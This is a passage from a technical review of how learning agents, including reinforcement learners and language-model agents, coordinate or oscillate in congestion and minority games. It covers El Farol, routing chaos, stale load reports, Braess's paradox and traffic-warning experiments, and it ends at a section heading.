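If all six agents raise their probability of entering to 0.4 together, the reward for entering is 1 lower than for staying out, so they all lower that probability. Shared errors in the total number of entrants therefore shrink, but differences between individual agents grow. This makes the mixed equilibrium a saddle point, which attracts play from some directions and repels it in others.

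Near the mixed equilibrium, the learning equation for simple reinforcement implies that a shared error initially shrinks N − 1 times as fast as individual differences grow, or five times as fast in this example. A group can therefore reach the right total long before its members have sorted themselves, and over a short period it may appear to be approaching the mixed equilibrium. Earlier experiments with people had found this pattern, but some lasted only 20 rounds and others kept changing the capacity.

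Duffy and Hopkins had groups of people play the same game for 100 rounds. In some groups, people were told only their own payoff after each round. In others, they knew the payoff rule and also learned how many people had entered and what each option had paid. A third set of groups also saw what each person had chosen and earned. Groups whose members saw only their own payoffs began to approach a pure equilibrium near the end. The extra information given to the second set made little difference, but groups that could see individual choices and earnings sorted themselves much sooner.

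None of the learning models predicted this effect, because an agent can calculate its payoffs without knowing what each of the others chose. A plausible explanation is that people recognized who entered regularly and stopped competing with them, which a model that learns only from payoffs cannot do.

### Reinforcement at the El Farol bar

Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, extended the sorting result to the El Farol bar problem, where the payoff drops suddenly at capacity. He used simple reinforcement because people who stay home generally don't know what the evening was like. In the long run, his agents divide into those who always go and those who almost never go.

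This happens because regulars and absentees have different experiences of the bar. Suppose 59 people go every week. Anyone else who goes becomes the 60th visitor and always finds the bar crowded. The regulars have a good evening whenever no extra visitor comes, so they keep going. Arthur's agents decide from forecasts alone, so a good evening does not make them more likely to return.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, studied a version with 101 agents that use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation. The situation here is last week's attendance, and the actions are going and staying home. An agent wins 1 point if it is in the minority and nothing otherwise. After each round, it updates the value of the action it took:

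new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × expected value of the next situation).

Q-learning agents make finer adjustments than players in the minority game. *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation* (2025) explains that minority game players choose between whole strategy tables, while Q-learning agents learn a preference for each situation separately.

A setting called temperature controls how much the agents explore. If one action is worth 0.1 more than the other, an agent chooses it almost every time at a temperature of 0.01, 73% of the time at 0.1 and 52% at 1. The group's behaviour changes as the temperature rises:

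| Temperature | Typical attendance | Variance divided by N |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.012 | Often a repeating cycle, sometimes an almost even split | From about 0.25 near zero down to 0.0025 |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | Either 50 or 51 in every round | 0.0025 |
| 0.24 to about 5 | Irregular, with large swings in part of this range | Rises above 0.25, then returns towards it |
| Above about 5 | Almost the same as with coin flips | About 0.25 |

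At very low temperatures, agents hardly explore, and small early differences in value turn into firm habits. The group can then get stuck in a cycle of attendance figures, which lasts if every agent wins at least once per cycle. Even so, about 30% of runs at these temperatures reach the almost even split. A little more exploration breaks up the cycles. *Artificial intelligence meets minority game* (2018) also found that exploration helped, as players that had been switching sides together every round each gradually settled on one side.

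In the middle range, 50 agents always go to the bar, 50 always stay home and one keeps switching. Whichever group the switcher joins has 51 members and loses, so the switcher loses every round, while each of the others wins half the time. The switcher never develops a preference because it gets no reward from either action, and its random switching lets both fixed groups win often enough to keep their habits. Chance early in the game determines which agent ends up in this role.

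Each round has 50 winners, which is the best possible result for the group, but one agent never wins. If every agent chose by flipping a coin, each would win about 46% of the time.

Above a temperature of 0.24, the fixed groups break down. Some agents keep a strong preference for long periods, while others choose almost at random. The agents with strong preferences can be unevenly divided between the bar and home, and this imbalance changes slowly. The imbalance and the other agents' random choices together make attendance vary more than it would if every agent flipped a coin. At higher temperatures, no agent keeps a strong preference.

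Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern with up to 1,001 agents and with other capacities. But a moderate temperature is not enough for good coordination. At a temperature of 0.1, the agents coordinated well if they changed their estimates slowly and gave future rewards a high weight, but they did worse than agents choosing by coin flip if they learned quickly and gave future rewards little weight. These results come from simulations, not from a proof like Whitehead's. Agents that use other learning rules can keep oscillating.

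### Correct totals without identical mixing

In an experiment by Selten and colleagues, *Commuters Route Choice Behaviour* (2007), groups of 18 people chose between a main road and a smaller side road for 200 rounds. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and six take the side road. The average split was very close to this, but the split in individual rounds kept fluctuating until the end. Telling people the travel times on both roads, rather than only the one they took, reduced the fluctuations slightly.

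In every session, people who changed roads more often tended to earn less. This is hard to reconcile with the symmetric mixed equilibrium, where frequent switching doesn't reduce average earnings. But people hadn't fully sorted themselves either, because the fluctuations continued.

Equilibrium therefore predicts average totals well, both for people and for simple learning programs. It predicts single rounds less reliably, as herding in the minority game shows. The prediction that identical agents will keep choosing with identical probabilities is much less accurate, because learning from payoffs tends to turn small differences into habits.

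Agents can also do better than independent random choices without sorting themselves. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* describes minority-game agents that adjust their probabilities directly from past payoffs, without estimating the value of each action. Each agent's choices remain almost random and no regulars or absentees emerge, so these agents come closest to identical mixing. Attendance still varies little, but only because the agents' choices are weakly anticorrelated, meaning that when one agent goes to a side, the others are slightly less likely to go there.

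## When learning oscillates instead of settling

Rosenthal's potential argument shows that if agents switch one at a time, and only when switching improves their own reward, they eventually stop switching. Learning agents usually all adjust after the same round, so each reacts to a crowd that is about to change. If 60% of drivers are on one of two identical roads, every driver has a reason to use that road less. The split moves towards even if they all cut back a little, but if they cut back enough, they overfill the other road and the next correction starts from a larger imbalance.

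### A map for two roads

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) shows when this overshooting dies away and when it continues. The agents in its model use multiplicative weights, a common learning rule in which an agent keeps a probability for each option and lowers it more when that option's cost is higher.

Let x be the share of agents on road 1 and N the total demand. The roads cost αNx and βN(1 − x), where α and β describe how quickly each road slows as it fills. The costs are equal at x = b = β/(α + β), which is the equilibrium and also has the lowest total cost. After each round, every agent learns both costs, multiplies its probability for each road by (1 − ε)^cost, and rescales the two results to add up to 1. Here ε is the learning rate. The new share is

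x' = x(1 − ε)^(αNx) / [x(1 − ε)^(αNx) + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^(βN(1 − x))].

Dividing top and bottom by (1 − ε)^(αNx) leaves only the cost difference, which is (α + β)N(b − x). With a = (α + β)N × ln(1/(1 − ε)), the formula becomes

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b))).

The number a measures how strongly the group reacts in one round. It grows with the learning rate, demand and the steepness of the costs.

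The same rule is simpler in terms of the odds x/(1 − x). Each round, the logarithm of the odds falls by a(x − b). Near equilibrium, a small error e in the share corresponds to an error of e/(b(1 − b)) in the log odds, and the update subtracts ae from it. The error in the share therefore changes from e to about

e × (1 − ab(1 − b)).

It shrinks only if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, so the equilibrium is stable when a is below 2/(b(1 − b)). This threshold is 8 for identical roads and about 22 if 90% of agents use one road at equilibrium.

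The table shows how a group divides between two identical roads when 60% of its agents start on road 1. For a = 10, exp(10 × 0.1) is about 2.72, so road 1's next share is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40 × 2.72) = 0.36.

| a | Share on road 1 in the first four rounds | Long run | Average cost relative to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.53, 0.51 | Settles at 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Settles at 0.50 | 1 |
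| 6 | 0.60, 0.45, 0.52, 0.49 | Settles at 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.60, 0.36, 0.70, 0.24 | Alternates between 0.14 and 0.86 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.99, 0.01 | Alternates between 0.01 and 0.99 | 1.97 |

Learning is fastest at a = 4, where one round removes almost all the error. A designer tuning the agents for speed would choose a value near 4, and demand would then only have to double to reach the threshold.

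The oscillation depends on agents updating simultaneously. If a random half of them update in each round, the average correction near equilibrium is half as large and the threshold doubles to 16.

In the earlier two-road game, a trip takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on that road. The fixed 20 minutes cancel out, and (α + β)N is 160. Drivers who cut their probability of choosing a road by about 6% for every minute of travel, before rescaling, have a = 10 and oscillate. At 3% per minute, a is about 4.9 and they settle. But if twice as many of these drivers use the same roads, a rises to 9.7 and they oscillate, although none of them has changed how they learn. Chotibut and colleagues call the demand at which oscillation begins the network's "carrying capacity".

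### Averages that match equilibrium

Even when play never settles, the average share on road 1 converges to b for any starting split and any value of a. After T rounds, the log odds have fallen by a times the sum of the deviations x − b. Chotibut and colleagues show that the share always stays at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1, so the log odds are bounded, and so is the sum. The average deviation is this sum divided by T, so it approaches zero as T grows.

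The costs do not average out in the same way, because more agents are on a road when it is crowded. The average cost is

1 + (variance of x) / (b(1 − b))

times the optimum. For identical roads it approaches 2 as a grows, which is the worst possible value and means that everyone crowds onto one road and then the other. The price of anarchy of 1 does not rule this out, because these agents never reach an equilibrium.

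An evaluator who looks only at averages for each resource can miss the problem. Suppose the drivers in the 20-to-100-minute game have a = 10. Over many days, each road would have an average travel time of 60 minutes and carry half of all trips, as it would at equilibrium. But on any given day, about 86% of drivers are on the road that takes 88 minutes and 14% are on the one that takes 32, so the average trip takes 80 minutes. With AI agents, an evaluator would miss the same loss by measuring only average load per server or tool, but would detect it by measuring average delay per request.

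A driver who always took the same road would average 60 minutes, 20 fewer than the learner. This gap is the learner's regret, the amount by which its average travel time exceeds that of the best single road in hindsight. Multiplicative weights is known as a no-regret rule, meaning that its average regret falls to zero over time, but this holds only if the learning rate shrinks appropriately. With a fixed rate and too much demand, average regret stays positive.

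### Chaos on unequal roads

If the roads are identical, the most complicated possible behavior is a two-round cycle. If they differ, rising demand leads to a cycle of two rounds, then four, and eventually to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues define chaos as the existence of uncountably many starting splits such that the sequences from any two of them keep coming arbitrarily close together and then moving apart again.

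An easily checked sign of chaos is a starting share that falls in the first update but is above its starting value after the third. With b = 0.7 and a = 20, a share of 0.90 falls to 0.14, rises to almost 1 and then drops to 0.97, which is still above 0.90. A group that shows this sign can still settle into a regular cycle from many starting splits.

*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to a family of learning rules that minimize total past travel time plus a penalty for extreme probabilities. Multiplicative weights belongs to this family, with a penalty based on entropy. For any fixed learning rate, enough demand on unequal roads leads to chaos, but each road's average share of the traffic still converges to the equilibrium.

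Some of these rules can also keep a group from settling even when its equilibrium is locally stable. For one penalty with b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, a is below the local threshold of about 3.28, so the group returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance, but it never settles from other starting splits. Testing how agents recover from small shocks would therefore not rule out large, lasting swings. Multiplicative weights does not have this problem, because below its threshold every split that uses both roads leads to equilibrium.

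A shrinking learning rate helps, but it may take too long. Suppose ε is 1/√n in round n. In the 20-to-100-minute game, a falls below 8 after about 420 rounds, or more than a year of daily commuting. With ten times as many drivers on the same roads, this takes about 40,000 rounds, or 110 years. If demand grows in proportion to √n, it can cancel out the falling learning rate forever. *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023) still finds chaos when agents adjust their learning rates during play, for example by raising them when the two routes seem equally good.

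These proofs mostly treat agents as a continuous crowd whose members see how every option performs. Small groups with less information can also fail to reach equilibrium. Chotibut and colleagues cite simulations by Appavoo and colleagues in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. Neither multiplicative weights nor a version that uses only the chosen network's performance reached equilibrium, and both did worse than simple greedy rules.

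### Conditions that guarantee convergence

Other proofs show that agents can learn simultaneously and still settle. In *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021) studied agents whose actions can affect both current rewards and the environment's future state. An agent's policy gives its probability of taking each action in each state. The game is a Markov potential game if a single function, the same for all agents, changes by exactly as much as an agent's expected long-run reward whenever that agent alone changes its policy.

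In independent policy gradient, each agent shifts its policy slightly in the direction that most increases its own expected reward. In a Markov potential game, the same shift in that agent's policy is also in the direction that most increases the potential. When all agents move at once, their steps add up to one uphill step on the potential. A short enough step cannot overshoot, because the slope of the potential changes only gradually.

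For n agents with at most A actions each, the proof sets the step size at

(1 − γ)³ / (2nγA),

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of future rewards. With 100 agents, two actions and γ = 0.9, this is about 0.000003. The theorem guarantees that at some point within a fixed number of updates, no agent could gain more than ε by changing its policy. (In this and the following results, ε is a tolerance, not a learning rate.) For these 100 agents and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 29 billion updates even if all its other constants equal 1. It is a worst-case limit, so actual learning may be much faster.

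The theorem also assumes that agents know exactly how a change in policy would affect their expected reward. If they have to estimate this from their own experience, each must sometimes act at random. Otherwise some actions become so rare that the estimates are too noisy to use.

*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) proves a stronger kind of convergence for a related method, in which the policies themselves approach equilibrium and stay near it if the step size is small enough. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Fast Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient for Markov Potential Games*, give a faster rate for agents that can evaluate their policies exactly. In a game with a single state, the usual form of natural policy gradient updates probabilities by the same exponential formula as multiplicative weights. The guarantees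 and the chaos results are therefore compatible, because they describe essentially the same rule with small and large steps, respectively.

An agent that queries one search tool usually doesn't find out how long the others would have taken. Researchers call this bandit feedback. The agent learns nothing about options it avoids, so it has to keep trying all of them. No-regret rules designed for a single agent also may not lead to equilibrium when everyone uses them, according to *Taming the Exponential Action Set* (2023). The paper describes an online gradient method for congestion games that achieves both low regret and an approximate equilibrium. *Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2024) also aims for both, in a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of agents and resources.

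The table compares how quickly the proven limits grow as the required precision increases.

| Method | What each agent must know | Growth in the limit when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Natural policy gradient (Sun and colleagues) | The exact value of its policy | 2 times |
| Policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | The exact effect of changing its policy | 4 times |
| Online gradient method for congestion games | The costs of the resources it used | 32 times |
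| Policy gradient from samples (Leonardos and colleagues) | Its own states, actions and rewards | 64 times |

The conditions for settling are harder to meet when agents belong to different operators. The safe step size depends on how many agents there are and how steeply costs rise, and an operator may not know either. Each operator also has a reason to prefer that its agents adapt quickly, although the resulting instability affects everyone. Learning fails to settle only when agents react strongly to costs, but the reaction doesn't have to be extreme. In the commuting example, a cut of 5% per minute of travel is enough.

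The guarantee also does not cover some shared resources, because a game can have a potential in every state and still not be a Markov potential game. In one example from Leonardos and colleagues, the rewards in each state are fixed, but one agent earns only in state 0 and the other only in state 1. The next state depends on whether their actions match, so each tries to outguess the other and no equilibrium in fixed choices exists. The problem disappears if actions cannot affect the next state. Servers that start each round empty meet this condition, but if a backlog carries over, their operator would have to establish a potential in some other way.

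### Trained agents

In simulations with Q-learning, a group can approach an even split and then lose it again. In *Artificial intelligence meets minority game*, 5,001 agents chose between two resources, each with room for half of them. The agents learned quickly, with a learning rate of 0.9, and acted at random 2% of the time. In each round, an agent that had been switching between resources had about a 1% chance of settling on one, whereas a settled agent had about a 0.1% chance of starting to switch. The swings in the number of agents at each resource therefore shrank.

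As the switchers settled, the remaining random choices mattered more. With this group size and exploration rate, chance alone moves attendance by roughly ten agents. Once the regular swing was about that small, the same resource could be overcrowded twice in a row. This led agents that had settled there to start switching, which set off a burst of large swings before the group began to converge again. So the random choices that had helped switchers settle also caused the relapses. The effect depends on group size because random variation is proportionally smaller in larger groups.

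Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, found nearly perfect coordination at moderate temperatures. Their agents explored less when one option looked clearly better, while these agents acted at random at a fixed rate. An exploration setting that works for one learning rule may therefore not work for another.

In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated self-driving vehicles that share roads with human drivers. The vehicles use reinforcement learning to choose between a shorter route on which they must give way and a slightly longer one with priority. They converged to the optimal solution faster when each vehicle's reward included its effect on others as well as its own travel time. Travel time on the shorter route also depends on traffic on the longer one, so this is not a simple congestion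 game, and guarantees for congestion games don't automatically carry over. The result from this small network also does not show how quickly vehicles would settle in a city.

Oscillation can benefit the group when the equilibrium is poor. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) studies commuters who choose between minor roads and a highway overpass. When they learned quickly from their own trips and slowly from those of others, they fell into cycles with average payoffs above the Nash equilibrium. When the speeds were reversed, they settled at the equilibrium and earned less. Cycles can only hurt the group in Chotibut and colleagues' two-road model, because the equilibrium there is already the best possible split.

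Language-model commuters can also oscillate, but they do not update a set of probabilities after each trip, so neither the thresholds nor the guarantees apply to them directly.

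## Public reports and forecasts that every agent sees

In the routing model of Chotibut and colleagues, every agent learned both roads' costs after each round, and the group oscillated if the agents reacted strongly. An operator might try to steady such a group by publishing current queue lengths, routes that some agents don't know about, or a forecast of what the others will do, but each of these can also make the outcome worse.

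### Old load reports

Mitzenmacher (2000), in *How Useful is Old Information?*, asked which server an agent should send a new job to when the agent only knows how busy each server was at some earlier time. Suppose ten servers each finish one job per second, eight new jobs arrive per second, and a public board updates the queue lengths every five seconds. If all agents choose the shortest queue on the board, one server gets 40 jobs before the next update and finishes only five of them, while the other nine servers get none. After the update, the agents all switch to another server, and the same thing happens there.

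If the board refreshes every tenth of a second, less than one job arrives between refreshes on average, and the same rule works well. Mitzenmacher showed that joining the shortest reported queue is better than choosing at random when the reports are not too old. But Brooker (2012) explains on his engineering blog that constantly sharing exact load figures can add a lot of overhead, so it is tempting to let each source of requests use a cached copy.

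One remedy is for each agent to pick its own two servers at random and use the one with the shorter queue on the public board. In the example, only one agent in five has the least busy server in its pair, so that server gets about eight of the 40 jobs.

### Routes that get worse when more drivers know them

In 1968, Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make everyone's trip longer. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) ask whether learning about an existing road can have the same effect. In their model, drivers can only use roads they know, and in equilibrium each driver takes the fastest route along those roads. The informational paradox occurs when drivers who learn about more roads end up with longer trips than before.

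*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) uses a network in which eighteen drivers travel from O to D through either L or R. On the route through L, each driver loses 10 points for every driver on the first leg, then a fixed 210 points on the second. The route through R has the same two kinds of leg in the reverse order. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and every driver loses 300 points.

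A free link from L to R lets drivers combine the two variable legs. With 18 drivers, a variable leg costs at most 180, so replacing a fixed leg with a variable one always saves money. If all 18 know about the link, they all use it and pay 360 each.

If only k drivers know about it and the others split evenly, the informed drivers pay 180 + 10k and the others pay 300 + 5k:

| Drivers who know about the link | Cost to an informed driver | Cost to an uninformed driver |
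|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 300 |
| 6 | 240 | 330 |
| 12 | 300 | 360 |
| 18 | 360 | – |

Informed drivers improve on the original figure of 300 only if fewer than 12 drivers know about the link. But each driver is better off knowing about it, whatever the others know.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the paradox cannot occur if the network is a chain of sections in which every route through a section includes at least one road that no other route uses. Few real road networks meet this condition. They also prove that in any network that doesn't meet it, some set of travel times produces the paradox. In simulations, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020, *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*) found that the original Braess paradox can also persist when drivers choose routes from their own experience or from information like that in navigation apps.

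Separate servers or parallel roads meet the condition because each option is its own route. Telling agents about an additional server therefore cannot hurt them if the group reaches equilibrium. It can hurt them if jobs pass through several shared stages or the group does not reach equilibrium.

### How much weight a public signal deserves

Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin (2002) studied people who try to estimate an unknown quantity and also want their answers to be close to everyone else's. Each person sees one public and one private signal. If the signals are equally accurate, someone who cares only about the quantity gives each a weight of one half. Someone who also wants to match others gives the public signal more weight, because it helps predict their answers. In equilibrium its weight is 1/(2 − r), where r is the importance of matching. With r = 0.5 this is two thirds, so an error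 in the public signal affects everyone's answer more than the signal's accuracy justifies.

Players in a congestion game want to choose differently from each other, which roughly corresponds to a negative r. With r = −0.5, the weight of the public signal falls to 0.4. Rational players should therefore rely somewhat less on public information, because others are reacting to it too. But the weight never falls below zero, so players in this model have no reason to all do the opposite of what the signal suggests.

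### Fifty agents and a traffic warning

Language-model agents did just that in the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues, where a road with n of N drivers takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. The researchers ran groups of 50 agents for 60 rounds, using the model GPT-5.4 mini without extended reasoning, and changed only the daily traffic broadcast. It took one of four forms:

- no report
- yesterday's travel times on both roads
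- a tip naming the road that had been less crowded yesterday
- the same tip, with a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested

The table gives results from ten runs of each version, leaving out the first five rounds.

| Broadcast | Median travel time (minutes) | Agents choosing yesterday's less crowded road | Agents changing roads each day |
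|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 | 96% | 99% |
| Travel times | 71 | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 7% |

An even split would take 60 minutes, and independent coin flips would average 60.8.

Without a report, the agents saw only their own recent trips, but this was enough to make them switch roads together. In one run, 29 agents took one road and 21 took the other, and the 29 had a slow trip. The next day all 29 switched and 19 of the 21 stayed, so 48 agents ended up on the same road. After that, almost everyone changed roads every day.

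With the warning, about 96% of agents stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. Hardly any switched, although at a split of 47 to 3, an agent that switched alone would have saved 69 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues call a run frozen if the split is very uneven, few agents switch, and the same road has the majority for at least ten rounds in a row. All ten runs with the warning froze, and none had recovered when the researchers extended them to 100 rounds.

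The forecast in the warning was wrong every day because the agents expected others to switch and stayed put themselves. The next morning's tip then named the same empty road. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion, although these explanations may not show how the model chose.

In warned groups of 20, agents switched roads after only 3% of slow trips on average. The few that tried the empty road and had a fast trip went back to the crowded road the next day. The reinforcement learners described earlier behave differently, because they repeat choices that brought high rewards.

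Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning reduced the average trip from 95 to 86 minutes, and only two of five runs froze. Adding the same figures to the tip alone increased the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents followed the tip. Results also depended on the warning's wording, as groups still froze with one paraphrase but not with another, which brought the average trip down to 83 minutes.

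### Separating bias from variation

Groups without a report and groups with the warning had almost equally long trips. Ezaki and colleagues split trip length into two parts and show that the reasons were opposite.

Let f be the share of agents who choose yesterday's less crowded road. With f on that road and 1 − f on the other, the earlier formula for the average trip gives

60 + 160(f − ½)² minutes.

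Over many days, the average of (f − ½)² equals the squared distance of the mean of f from one half, plus the variance of f. The average trip therefore takes

60 + 160(mean of f − ½)² + 160 × (variance of f) minutes.

The first added term is the time lost to a steady bias towards or away from the less crowded road, and the second is the time lost to day-to-day variation in the response. If f is always 0.2, the first term is 14.4 minutes and the second is zero. If f alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, there is no bias on average, so the first term is zero and the second is 14.4 minutes.

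| Broadcast | Cost of bias (minutes) | Cost of variation (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 34 | 0.1 |
| Travel times | 6 | 5 |
| Tip | 0.4 | 4 |
| Tip and warning | 34 | 0.2 |

Nearly all agents moved to the less crowded road without a report, and nearly all avoided it with the warning. The cost of variation is low in both cases because it measures changes in how agents respond, not movement between roads. The group without a report switched roads every day but always responded the same way.

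### Changing the message or its audience

A group stuck on one road could still respond to a new message. In five runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with travel times in round 31. Between 96% and 100% of agents immediately chose the road that had been almost empty, so the congestion moved there and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips averaged 67 to 74 minutes in rounds 36 to 50. When they instead replaced travel times with the tip and warning, no agent took the less crowded road in the next round, and the average trip rose from 72 minutes to between 91 and 96. The first change removed the warning and added travel times at the same time, so it doesn't show what removing the warning alone would do.

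Warning only some of the agents worked better than warning all or none. In groups of 20, some agents got the tip and warning while the others got yesterday's travel times:

| Agents warned | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median travel time (minutes) | 71 | 65 | 69 | 80 | 95 |

The two responses partly cancel out. About 69.5% of agents who see travel times choose the less crowded road, compared with 3.8% of those who get the warning. If both groups kept these habits when mixed, warning 30% of agents would put an average of 50% on the less crowded road. In groups of 50, the best result came with 12 warned agents, or 24%.

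This calculation predicts an average trip of 60.2 minutes with five warned agents out of 20, but the actual median was 65. The calculation leaves out day-to-day variation and any change in behaviour from mixing the groups. At its best, partial warning did only about as well as giving everyone only the tip.

### Other models and reasoning settings

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the comparison between the tip and the warning with other models and settings, running each combination five times. The first row of the table shows GPT-5.4 mini at a higher temperature, which makes its answers more random.

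| Model and setting | Travel time with tip (minutes) | Travel time with warning (minutes) | Following the tip, without and with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 63.9 | 91.5 | 50%, 6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 69%, 26% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 58%, 21% |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 36%, 19% |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5%, 7% |
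| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 26%, 13% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 24%, 13% |

The warning made agents less likely to follow the tip in every row except GPT-6 Luna with medium reasoning, where almost no agents followed it anyway. The time this added depended on how often the group followed the tip without the warning. Claude and Gemini agents already tended to avoid the recommended road. The warning strengthened this bias, which added 12.5 minutes for Claude and 10.7 for Gemini, but it also made their response steadier, which saved 9.8 and 5.4 minutes.

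Reasoning had no consistent effect. It weakened avoidance in GPT-5.4 mini, and none of that model's runs with reasoning froze. GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, froze in all ten runs at its default of medium reasoning, even in the five without the warning. In one run with the tip alone, 88% of Luna's stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or causing congestion, versus 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. Agents can evidently produce the harmful forecast themselves, so removing it from the broadcast is not always enough.

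### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game for 40 rounds in twelve rooms of 20. Six rooms saw the previous day's travel times, and the other six saw the tip and warning. Trips averaged 62.0 minutes in the first six rooms and 61.8 in the others, about the same as with coin flips. GPT agents in groups of 20 averaged 73 and 96 minutes in the same two conditions.

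Some people usually took the less crowded road and others usually avoided it, so their choices were not random. These habits persisted. The correlation between a person's tendency in the first and second halves of the game was 0.73 with travel times and 0.81 with the warning, compared with 0.14 and 0.23 among GPT agents. After the game, 47 people in the warned rooms said they had usually taken the other road because they expected people to switch, while 38 said they had taken the road that looked faster. Many people reasoned as the agents did, but enough others did the opposite to keep the roads balanced.

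This comparison is not entirely fair, because the agents' prompt asked them to consider how other drivers might react to the same information and the human instructions did not. People also earned a bonus of up to £2 for short trips. The instruction to anticipate others cannot alone explain why the warning affected the agents so much, since agents who got only the tip were given it too. But it may have made all the agents more inclined to avoid the recommended road.

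In a second experiment, another 240 people shared 24 rooms with GPT agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many or which ones.

| Agents among 20 players | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Room average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

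With five agents, the people could balance out the agents' choices, and everyone had similar travel times. When 15 agents take the same road, the five people can't balance the traffic even if they all take the other one. The agents would then need 80 minutes and the people 40, for an average of 70. The actual results were close to these figures, so the people had done nearly all they could to relieve the crowded road.

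People seem to have learned this from their own trips. In rooms with 15 agents, the share of people following the tip rose from 62% in rounds 2 to 5 to 95% in the last ten rounds. But they were poor at estimating how many agents there were. When AI agents made up 25%, 50% and 75% of players, people guessed 63%, 67% and 69% on average.

If these had been real trips, the agents' owners would have lost time while everyone else gained, but the experiment did not test this with real clients.

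The statistical evidence from the mixed rooms is also weaker than it first appears. The researchers compared eight sets of three rooms, with each room in a set having a different number of agents. In every set, traffic was more uneven with 15 agents than with five. Under their test, this result has a probability of 1/256 if there is no effect and the sets are independent. But some sets shared recruitment sessions, and treating connected sets as single units raises the probability to 1/16 or 1/4, depending on which connections count. The researchers also ran some rooms after seeing earlier results.

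### How agents see their own history

Public reports are only part of what an agent reads. Goodyear and colleagues kept the game the same and varied how prompts described past rounds. Eighteen agents built on GPT-4o, an older model, played 40 rounds on the L and R network described above, once with the link and once without it.

The descriptions differed in three ways. The prompt contained either a full chat transcript, including the agent's earlier answers, or a summary of past rounds. It showed the agent's own choices, either alone or with the number of drivers on each route. And it gave either the agent's payoff or its regret, which is how much higher its payoff would have been on the best route that round.

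Each agent started a round with 400 points and kept what was left after subtracting its travel cost. If 13 agents took one route and five took the other, each agent on the busier route kept 60 points. If only one of them had switched, it would have kept 130, so its regret was 70. To work out its regret from its payoff, an agent would have to calculate the cost of the route it didn't take.

In the network with the link, all 18 agents use it at equilibrium. The table shows how many did so on average.

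| Past rounds shown as | Payoffs, everyone's choices | Payoffs, own choices only | Regret, everyone's choices | Regret, own choices only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 4.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary | 10.9 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

In an earlier experiment with people, the average was 14.8. Agents given summaries, regret or only their own choices came closer to equilibrium. But at this equilibrium everyone pays 360 instead of 300, so agents earned less when they better predicted which choice would benefit them individually.

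In the network without the link, the even split is both the equilibrium and the best outcome. With almost every description, each route averaged about nine agents, but the split in individual rounds was often very uneven. About 40% of agents took the less crowded route when given summaries, but only about 15% did when given full transcripts. With a constant split of 15% to 85%, agents lose an average of 344 points, compared with 304 for a split of 40% to 60%.

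Some agents made the opposite mistake from the warned drivers. In one transcript, an agent predicted that many drivers would leave the crowded route for the other one, and then took that other route too. Goodyear and colleagues take each such example from one agent in the last round of one run, so they illustrate possible errors but don't show how common those errors were.

Goodyear's agents switched less often when they saw only their own choices. In the experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, agents who saw only their own trips switched almost every day, and adding travel times helped. The two experiments used different models. Goodyear's agents also saw every past round and had to reason step by step, whereas the agents in the other experiment saw five days and gave a one-sentence reason. Neither experiment shows which difference matters, so showing agents less about others is not a safe general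 rule.

### When the format alone aligns agents

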